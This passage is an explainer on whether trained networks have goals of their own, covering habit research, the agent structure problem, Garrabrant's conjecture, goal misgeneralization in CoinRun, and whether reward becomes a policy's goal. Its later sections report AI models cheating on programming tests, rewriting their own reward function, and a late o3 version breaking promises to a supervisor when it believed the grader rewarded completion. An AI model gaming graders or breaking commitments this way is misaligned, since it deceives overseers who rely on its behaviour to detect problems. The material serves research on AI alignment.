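People can also fail this test. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023) describes a study by Neal, Wood and colleagues in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they said they disliked the stale popcorn.

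### Why a stored value misses the change

The usual explanation distinguishes two ways of learning from reward. A model-based learner predicts what an action will lead to and evaluates the result, so once the food is bad, it rates pressing as bad too. A model-free learner stores a value for pressing, built up from past rewards, and doesn't use any prediction about the food.

Suppose a model-free rat has learned that pressing is worth 1, and the food is now worth −1. After each press it moves the stored value Q a tenth of the way toward the reward r it just received:

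Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q).

In the unrewarded test, r is 0 on every press, so Q falls at the same rate whether or not the food has lost its value, and the experimenter sees no difference between the groups. If pressing delivers the devalued food, Q falls below zero after seven presses.

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* links model-free learning to amortized optimization and model-based learning to direct optimization. A distilled chess network is less able to adapt than the model-free rat, because its weights are frozen and it can't learn from losing. A meta-learned policy can do at least as well as the rat, since it receives the results of its actions. It might also pass the unrewarded test if it had trained on many tasks where outcomes changed in value and its input showed those changes.

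### Whether habits have goals

Psychologists disagree about whether failing the devaluation test means that an action has no goal. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska argue that habits respond to the value of a goal and the chance of achieving it, but more slowly than other actions, probably because people pay less attention to the consequences of routine actions. On this view, the cinemagoer eating stale popcorn has a goal but hasn't reconsidered how to pursue it.

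Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reply in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* that familiar surroundings trigger habits directly. In their example, a professor sets off along a usual path across campus and finds it blocked. The surroundings start the walk, and the goal of reaching the destination becomes active only at the barrier, where the professor chooses another route. They cite evidence from animal learning, neuroscience and computational modelling, along with direct tests that found habits did not depend on implicit goals.

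*Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* continues the exchange, arguing that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. It also disputes their reanalysis of data from an earlier experiment, saying that a finer analysis supports the goal account.

Part of the difficulty is that many psychologists define a habit as behaviour driven by a stimulus. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* points out that this definition contains causal assumptions that experiments have to establish. An experimenter can show fairly easily that a cue affects behaviour by adding or removing the cue. Showing that no goal operates between the cue and the behaviour is harder, because someone can always propose another goal, such as saving effort or finishing what is in the bucket. The all-purpose utility function creates the same problem for computer programs.

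*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* suggests a more practical distinction. An action is goal-directed if it varies more with the presence of a desired outcome than with the context, and habitual if the reverse is true. Someone who drinks beer after work to get drunk would accept a different drink with the same effect, while someone with a beer habit might not. Goal-directedness is then a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it without deciding what happens inside the person.

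Habits and goals can also work together. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli in which people combine several actions, such as the steps of making tea, into one unit. They choose the unit to reach a goal and then carry out its steps automatically. A chess program would work similarly if it searched for a good opening and then played the first ten moves from memory. A test of this program would suggest a habit or a goal depending on whether it examined a single memorized move or the choice of opening.

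### From good performance to inner structure

The tests so far require someone to change the world and watch how the system responds. Some researchers hope to prove that a system which performs well in enough different environments must have the internal structure of an agent. They call this the agent structure problem. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tentatively describes this structure as a model of the world, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of what the system values.

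The environments have to be varied. In mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always finds the exit, and nobody would call it much of an agent. Altair proposes the following procedure:

1. Take a large class of policies and run each one in every environment.
2. Keep only those that perform close to the best possible.
3. Remove any policy whose description exceeds a length limit.
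4. See whether the remaining policies become more agent-like as the runs get longer, the required performance rises and the length limit falls.

The length limit excludes lookup tables, since a table needs a row for every sequence of observations and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. The limit must still be high enough to allow at least one true agent, or it will exclude everything. Adding environments also excludes a table once one of them produces a case for which the table has no row.

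Alfred Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how large a table must be. If it stores N inputs and N outputs, all different, then even the most efficient code needs at least

2N log₂(2N) bits.

A program shorter than this that gives the right answer for all N inputs cannot be a table. Chess moves repeat across positions, so a chess table needs fewer bits for its outputs, but the positions alone still take N log₂(2N) bits. A table the size of the 8-billion-bit network from the earlier example could hold at most about 280 million positions. If the network chooses good moves in more positions than that, it isn't a table. At 40 new positions per game, about 7 million games would be enough to show this.

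This rules out very little. The network could still consist of thousands of rules of thumb, and it could contain smaller tables. Commenters on Harwood's post pointed out that most real programs mix calculation with lookup. For example, a program might reduce a number to its last digit and then look up that digit's square in a table of ten entries. Harwood replies that such a program has at least captured something about the function it computes.

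A stronger result concerns models of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider policies that receive a goal as input, such as "reach this state, then that one". They prove that if a policy succeeds often enough at goals with up to n steps, one can work out the probabilities that govern its environment from its choices alone. The error for a transition with probability P is at most

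√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where δ measures how far the policy may fall short of the best possible success rate. Suppose P is 0.75, as for the mouse on the ice, and the policy succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal one. With goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.065 of the truth. With 1,001 steps, it is within about 0.02.

The proof works by offering the policy choices between two incompatible goals. For example, one might offer the mouse a choice between slipping at most 20 times in the next 100 moves and slipping more than 20 times. Its choice indicates which outcome is more likely, and repeating the question with other numbers narrows down the probability of slipping.

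*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and cannot see the whole environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that no agent is likely to be competent at every goal in a very large world, so good performance implies an accurate model only of some transitions. Where a policy performs badly, an observer can't tell whether its model is wrong or its planning is poor.

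These theorems don't show that a policy plans. Richens and colleagues state that their result establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could work out the environment's probabilities from its entries. The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary chess network, which has no input for goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step without revealing anything about the environment's probabilities.

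Researchers have proved that a short enough program with enough correct answers is not a lookup table, and that a policy that handles enough goals that take many steps encodes information about how its world works. Nobody has proved that good performance requires a planning module or a representation of values. Altair wrote that the problem had not yet been stated even as a precise conjecture, and thought a counterexample, a robust policy with no agent-like structure, would be as interesting as a proof.

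### Whether amortized policies stay close to their training

Millidge argues that amortized agents are probably much safer overall than direct optimizers. With enough computation, a direct optimizer, such as a planner, can find a course of action unlike anything it has done before. An amortized policy generalizes from the solutions in its training data, so Millidge expects its behaviour in new situations to stay close to its past behaviour. Developers could then influence it through the choice of data as well as the reward, would see fewer sudden jumps in ability, and might predict from scaling laws how it would generalize.

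The chess results fit part of this. On boards with up to 15 knights, the network that Mészáros and colleagues trained still made legal moves 90% of the time but chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time, down from 56% on ordinary test positions. It played worse and did not discover a powerful new strategy. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, an unfinished note, similarly claims that language models succeed at a task only if their training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. But it also allows for success at rare tasks that a model can break down into common ones, which makes the theory hard to refute.

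Behaviour that stays close to training can still do harm when the situation changes. A chess network that keeps giving checkmate after the rule change loses, even though its behaviour is entirely predictable. Commenters on Millidge's essay also mention goal misgeneralization, in which a trained policy competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, which it can do without any internal search.

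Other objections concern the training data. One commenter argues that developers with more computing power would use it to give a reinforcement learner more experience. With enough exploration, the data would include the harmful strategies a planner might find, and the policy would learn them. Removing those strategies from the data could be as hard as stopping a planner from choosing them. Another commenter doubts that scaling laws measured on familiar data can predict behaviour on unfamiliar data, because nobody can list all the ways a situation might be new.

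Millidge recognizes that an amortized policy might contain a planner, but thinks a fixed number of layers makes a powerful one hard to build. Recurrent policies can learn something close to a planner, as the Sokoban network did. Meta-learned policies can solve new tasks by experimenting. Their behaviour stays close to training only in that they have learned how to explore, and the actions they settle on may be ones that no training task rewarded.

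The theorem about world models is another reason for doubt. A policy that handles many long goals encodes enough information, in principle, to plan for goals it never trained on, and this information is more accurate in more capable policies. It is unknown whether the policy can use this information in a single pass, but a planner built around it could. One commenter on Millidge's essay thought it quite likely that people would build planners on top of language models. Another could imagine a search that chooses among steps proposed by a language model, but didn't expect OpenAI or similar labs to produce one soon. Millidge also expects advanced AI to combine both kinds of components, relying mostly on the amortized ones, so the claim about safety would apply to only part of such a system.

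## Whether the goal belongs to the training process

If a frozen chess network keeps giving checkmate after the rules change so that checkmate loses the game, it is not choosing moves by their results. Its moves are still far too good to be an accident, so something must have directed them. According to one proposal, training did. Training was a goal-directed process that selected the moves, and the network only carries them out after training has ended. Kenton and colleagues come close to this view when they deny that a frozen policy is in general an agent but count the policy together with its training as one.

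The proposal claims that such good moves need a goal-directed source, and that the goal stays with that source instead of passing to the policy. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, because a goal-directed source can produce something with goals of its own, as parents do when they raise children.

### Garrabrant's conjecture

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant, roughly, an architecture with a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal, which is nearly the definition of a planner.

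In Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture, if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process drew the observer's attention to it. This allows for a lookup table that plays good chess but has no agent-like architecture itself, because someone has to fill in the table, and that may take a search. The clause about attention covers a short program that prints every possible chess table, including the excellent ones, with no agent anywhere in it. To find an excellent table in the output, one has to recognize good play or already know where to look. In a list of all networks of 8 billion bits, just giving the position of one network takes about 8 billion bits.

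Distilled networks fit Garrabrant's conjecture easily, because there is a search in their history. One network learned from Stockfish's scores, and AlphaGo Zero's learned from a tree search. The network that plays Sokoban is a better test, because it had no planner to copy during training. If the conjecture is right, either gradient descent itself counts as agent-like or researchers should find something agent-like inside the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found rival routes inside the network and a mechanism that selects one. A single case proves little, but this is the kind of result one would expect if Garrabrant were right.

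Garrabrant admitted that the question is not well specified. Defining agent-like behaviour as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the conjecture trivially true. The conjecture may also conflict with Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can use a program's code to determine any non-trivial fact about what it computes, so a neat match between a class of behaviours and a class of code seems doubtful. He hoped that a probabilistic version, covering the program's whole history, might still work.

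A commenter applied the conjecture to the digger wasp, *Sphex*. In the often-told story, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, and may repeat this dozens of times. Real wasps vary more than the story suggests. The commenter asked which description is right, that the wasp is not an agent or that it is part of a larger agent that searched in the world of ancestral wasps.

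The commenter thought the conjecture was almost guaranteed to be true if its terms were read loosely enough. If a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, then reliably bringing about a specific outcome requires both. One could ignore what the wasp seems to want and call evolution the real agent, with survival as its goal. Garrabrant did want to include evolution, but he suspected that agency comes in degrees and that evolution alone can't produce much more than wasp-like behaviour unless the creature it produces does some searching of its own. He also asked whether anyone could make the argument more like a formal proof.

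So the conjecture, if true, locates some planning in the neighbourhood of every good player. It doesn't settle whose goal the player serves.

### Functions that come from selection

Philosophers of biology face a related problem in explaining how a heart can be *for* pumping blood when nobody designed it. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they don't exist because of the noise. Ruth Millikan gave a stricter historical account in 1984, in which an item has the "proper function" of doing something if it descends, by copying, from earlier items that did it, and exists partly because they did. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, since its function depends on what its ancestors did.

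On Wright's account, the pattern detectors in a trained network also have functions, because they are there as a result of something they did in training. In the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, they reduced the error in predicting Stockfish's scores, so their function is to match those scores. That function is connected to winning only because the engineers chose a strong teacher. Millikan's account is harder to apply, because gradient descent adjusts one network and doesn't breed copies of it. But she also allows derived functions, which a thing gets from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's shade has the function of matching the background even if no ancestor had that shade, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. Training software could pass on a function to a network in the same way.

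In both accounts the function belongs to the network, as pumping belongs to the heart. But a heart doesn't want to pump, and a bottle cap doesn't want to hold water in, so having a function isn't enough for having a goal. Knowing the function also gives a reason to expect the network to do its job only in conditions like those of training. If the network fails in other conditions, the theory classifies the failure as a malfunction but doesn't predict it.

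Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) connects a system's history more closely to its goals by distinguishing two kinds of cause. When a room cools, a thermostat turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the *triggering* cause, and the electrician's wiring of the thermostat to the furnace is the *structuring* cause. If the electrician had wired the thermostat to the garage door, the same drop would open the garage. In a chess network, the position on the board triggers the move, and training is the structuring cause because it set up the network to respond to that position with that move.

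Dretske used the distinction to explain when a creature acts for its own reasons. Suppose some state in a rat's brain indicates that a tone is sounding, and pressing a lever during the tone brings food. Learning connects the state to pressing. From then on, the state causes pressing *because* of what it indicates, so Dretske counts it as a primitive belief. The rat's desire is for the food that reinforced the connection. The thermostat doesn't act for its own reasons, because the electrician's reasons explain its wiring. An inborn reflex doesn't count either. Natural selection explains why there are creatures with that reflex, but nothing the individual learned explains why it responds that way.

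A trained network could be like the rat, if training is more like a lifetime of learning, or like the reflex, if training is more like evolution. If it is like the rat, freezing the weights doesn't remove its desire, because the structuring cause has already had its effect. But it would desire whatever the updates reinforced. In the original AlphaGo, policy gradients reinforced winning. Distillation reinforces agreement with a search, so a distilled player would want, in Dretske's sense, to agree with the search, although in ordinary games nobody could tell this apart from wanting to win.

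The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". People like sugar because ancestors who liked it left more descendants, but someone eating cake isn't thinking about descendants and may be using contraception. The phrase also fits a frozen network, which will keep doing what training rewarded after that behavior stops being useful. But it is poor support for the idea that the network has no goals of its own, because people execute adaptations and also have goals.

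### The thesis that agency requires learning

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that an agent must control its actions and can gain this control only by learning. On this view, the mechanism behind the actions must belong to the agent, and an agent makes a mechanism its own by acquiring it through experience.

The main example is a small game in which an attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and a defender has to block the move. One defender learns. It starts by moving at random, and each success strengthens the link between the arrow it saw and the move it made. A second defender has the correct links built in and plays perfectly from the first round. According to Räz, the second defender lacks even rudimentary agency because its designers settled everything it does. Giving it a memory doesn't make it an agent. It could keep any move that earns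 a reward and switch when one fails, but if the designers wrote that rule in advance for every possible history, they are still in control.

After 250 rounds the arrows swap meanings. The success rate of one version of the learning defender falls from over 90% to under 10% and then recovers, while the perfect defender's falls to zero and stays there.

Frozen networks are a difficult case for this view. Räz requires that an agent's mechanism was learned and that it can change through interaction with the environment. A frozen network's mechanism was learned but can no longer change. If the second condition must hold at the moment of action, a network stops being an agent when an engineer freezes its weights, even though its next move is the same as it would have been before. It seems more natural to say that it is an agent that has stopped learning.

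Whether a network has agency also depends on how it learned. The network trained on Stockfish's scores never played a game during training, so it never learned from the results of its own moves. It resembles the perfect defender, with Stockfish in place of the designers. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which it had guided the moves, so its mechanism is more plausibly its own. By this standard, two networks that play identically could differ in agency. The meta-learned bandit player is harder to classify. It follows a fixed rule from histories to actions, like the defender with a memory, but nobody wrote the rule or foresaw the histories.

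### When the network and its training come apart

Even if the goal belongs to training, knowing what training rewarded may not be enough to predict a network's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feed-forward networks on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the far right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the networks still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

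*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a network keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues use the agents-and-devices test to distinguish it from a loss of skill. They moved the goal in a small maze and applied the test to a policy that still went to the old location. The test gave a 99.99% probability that this policy was an agent, compared with about 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere.

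The coin often lies in these networks' path, so they collect it more often than one might think. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained network's small advantage could come entirely from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. Networks that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. A network trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another had learned to open chests with keys in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, though half the keys were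 useless.

More varied training helps networks learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made the networks much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for a network to find it anywhere.

A defender of the proposal can reply that selection always allowed for malfunction. Training selected running to the right because it led to coins, so collecting coins is still what the network is for, and on the new levels it fails at its job. The trouble is that training gives no reason to pick the coin over the wall next to it. A policy-gradient update has the form

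w ← w + η · A(s, a) · ∇_w log π_w(a | s),

where w stands for the weights, η sets the size of the step, and A(s, a) is the action's advantage over what was expected. Reward enters only through A. Now imagine two training runs with the same levels and the same random numbers. One program pays 10 for touching the coin, and the other pays 10 for reaching the spot by the far wall where the coin lies. Every reward is the same in both runs, so every update is the same, and they end with identical networks. If a network's goal were whatever its training program rewarded, these two would have different goals, and no test of the networks could ever reveal it.

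A single training run may not have a single goal. In the CoinRun experiments, the reward was for the coin, and training used a second part of the network, a "critic", to estimate future reward. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy kept moving the character right, straight through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far, although the critic rated the spot just before the wall highest.

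### Whether reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner argued in an influential 2022 essay that reward is generally not what a trained policy optimizes. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the network. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. They don't strengthen button-seeking unless the robot was already acting to get the button pressed.

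The update rule supports the view that the goal belongs to the training process for a network like the one that plays CoinRun. That network receives the screen image as input but not the reward, so reward affects it only through weight updates and has no effect once the engineers freeze the weights. The argument is weaker for the meta-learned bandit player, which receives each reward as an input and uses it to choose the next action.

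Turner argues that training networks to get a lot of reward need not produce networks that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. If the target is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Inferring a network's goal from what training selects for would also imply that evolution, which selected for genetic fitness, must have produced creatures that care mainly about genetic fitness.

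One critic of Turner's essay proposed distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy. Reward can be the target of training without being the target of the network, just as evolution can optimize for fitness even though people don't. This distinction refines the idea that the goal belongs to training, and it is compatible with Turner's argument about networks' goals.

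Another complaint is that the essay deals with policy gradients and neglects methods like AlphaZero's. In a comment on *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, a later essay by Turner, Millidge points out that AlphaGo-style systems contain both a tree search that maximizes reward directly and heuristics distilled from that search. Turner agreed with several of Millidge's points. When the network plays without the search, only the heuristics remain.

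Language models have changed the debate because their training data describes reinforcement learning before they undergo any. Turner (2025), in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, withdrew the argument that networks can't learn to seek reward because they lack a concept of it early in training. But Turner still denied that models which cheat on programming tests are pursuing the reward signal, since typing in the expected answers is an unintended solution to the task. In an experiment by Anthropic, models that could rewrite their own reward function did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. One commenter agreed that this counts against models being pure reward-seekers, but thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 do "want" to solve the task, if "the task" means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended.

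In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on partly trained versions of o3 from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

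| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. On tests of programming style, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, while their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. When the researchers changed what the model believed about the reward, its behaviour changed to match. This resembles outcome devaluation, because a plain habit would not have changed with the belief.

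Højmark and colleagues note in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else. The result also may not carry over to a network that chooses in a single pass, because o3 writes out its reasoning before it acts.

The effect may not carry over to other language models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

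*Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should emerge. A network can earn reward in each environment through skills specific to it, and in the extreme case by memorizing a table of good actions. It can also reason about what the grader will reward. If that reasoning starts out with some advantage and carries over between environments at least as well as the specific skills do, then adding environments eventually makes it dominant. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments this takes, and the relationship is approximately a straight line on a log-log plot. The paper describes the model's simplifications as unrealistic. Apollo Research has since begun to measure the pressures that favor particular traits in real training runs. Its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating what makes a given trait more common.

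If the toy model is right, variety has a worse effect here than in CoinRun. Moving the coin breaks the link between reward and the far wall, and the network learns to pursue the coin. Varying the whole task breaks the link between reward and any particular object, and the grader is one of the few things left that always goes with reward. A language model can learn to please a grader, which the CoinRun network couldn't do because nothing on its screen represented one.

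### Finished training, chance copies and a regress

The simplest objection to placing the goal in the training process is that a chess network still adjusts its play after training has ended. If the opponent defends well on one side of the board, the network attacks on the other. An arrow, by contrast, can't correct for a gust of wind after release, so the archer did all the aiming. A defender of the training view can use Dretske's distinction to reply that training structured all of the network's responses in advance. That explains well why the network can adjust, but it is a less convincing reason to say that something other than the network is doing the adjusting.

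In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact replica of him. Similarly, a memory fault could in principle fill a computer with random bits that happen to match a trained chess network of 8 billion bits. The odds against this are about 10^(2.4 billion) to 1, but the copy would play exactly as well as the original. Because no process selected its moves, the copy has no proper functions on Millikan's account and never acquired control on Räz's.

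Defenders can accept this. They may say that a coincidence has no further explanation, and that a theory of where goals come from should treat it differently. The case also doesn't refute Garrabrant's conjecture if the conjecture is only probabilistic, and the clause about attention may cover it anyway, since a philosopher had to pick this network out of all the random ones. But someone playing against the copy should expect the same moves as from the original. A network's history is useful evidence about how it will behave when the network is unfamiliar, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows that two networks have the same weights.

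Gradient descent is also an odd candidate for having goals. It repeatedly computes which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss on the current examples, then makes them. It isn't a planner, because it doesn't predict what kind of player will result or compare that player with others. Hubinger and colleagues do count training as an optimizer, and training meets something like the standard of Kenton and colleagues, since a different reward would have led to a different policy. But these standards are loose, and the network may meet them as well. The Sokoban network represents two routes and selects one, which is closer to comparing plans than anything gradient descent does.

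AlphaGo Zero's training included a real planner, the tree search, which is the strongest candidate for having the goal of winning. But the search got its estimates from the network, so the network was part of the planner that trained it.

Finally, if a product's goals belong to whatever made it, it is hard to see where to stop, since engineers built the training process and evolution produced the engineers. In a 1987 essay, Dennett imagined someone who wants to sleep in a freezer until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect it. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its sleeping owner could not foresee. If the robot's goals are really the owner's because the owner built it for a purpose, then by the same reasoning human goals really belong to genes. Dennett accepted the parallel and concluded that all goals are derived in this way.

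One way to stop the regress is to require that the owner of a goal can represent the outcome and choose means to it. Evolution doesn't meet this requirement but engineers do, so the goal would belong to them rather than to the training process. The network could also qualify if it represents outcomes and selects among them itself.

### Explaining, predicting and assigning responsibility

Much of the disagreement arises because people treat several questions about whose goal it is as one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives part of the reason, which is that whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one counts. A policy looks adaptive if one compares its actions across different states, but fixed if one looks at a single state, where it always chooses the same action. Someone explaining a network's origins also has good reason to count the training as part of the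 system, while someone playing against the network does not.

Suppose a company trains a warehouse robot to fetch boxes, and the boxes always stand by the far wall during training. In the real warehouse, the robot runs past a box to the far wall and knocks over a worker. To explain why it runs to walls, we have to mention the reward for fetching boxes and where the boxes stood in training. But we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it wants to reach the far wall, and poorly by assuming that it wants boxes. Responsibility for the injury lies with the people who never moved the boxes during training, rather than with the robot or gradient descent, especially if those people knew how much a little variety had helped in CoinRun.

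| System | Where its behaviour came from | Best short guide to what it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Chess network trained on Stockfish's scores | Stockfish's search and the engineers who chose it as a teacher | "It wants to win", under the usual rules |
| CoinRun network | A reward for coins that always lay at the far right | "It wants to go right" |
| Meta-learned bandit player | Rewards on a great many machines | "It wants payouts", on machines like those in training |
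| Late version of o3 | Reinforcement learning with automatic graders | "It does what it thinks the grader rewards", in tasks like those tested |
| Chance copy of the chess network | Coincidence | The same as for the original |

The goal is attributed to the network in every entry of the last column, because the network is what acts, but in almost none of the entries in the middle column. An observer who only wants to predict the network's behavior can treat the goal as the network's while accepting that training put it there.

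Responsibility doesn't match either column. It isn't sensible to blame any of these systems, even where attributing a goal to it predicts its behaviour perfectly. A frozen network can't learn from a reprimand, except perhaps through its memory. The moral philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose view of control Räz draws on, also tie responsibility to mechanisms that respond to reasons and that an agent has made its own. The chance copy has no makers to blame, but anyone who knowingly used it would still be responsible for the results.

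Usually the makers or operators are responsible, though learning can weaken the case against them. Räz describes control as passing gradually from designers to the system that learns. If so, the designers may lose the ability to foresee what the system does well before it has enough control to be responsible for anything itself. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. The engineers could have found the CoinRun failure by moving a coin, so it is not a convincing example. The late version of o3 comes closer, because when its beliefs about the grader happen to match what its developers want, they cannot tell from its behaviour that anything is wrong.
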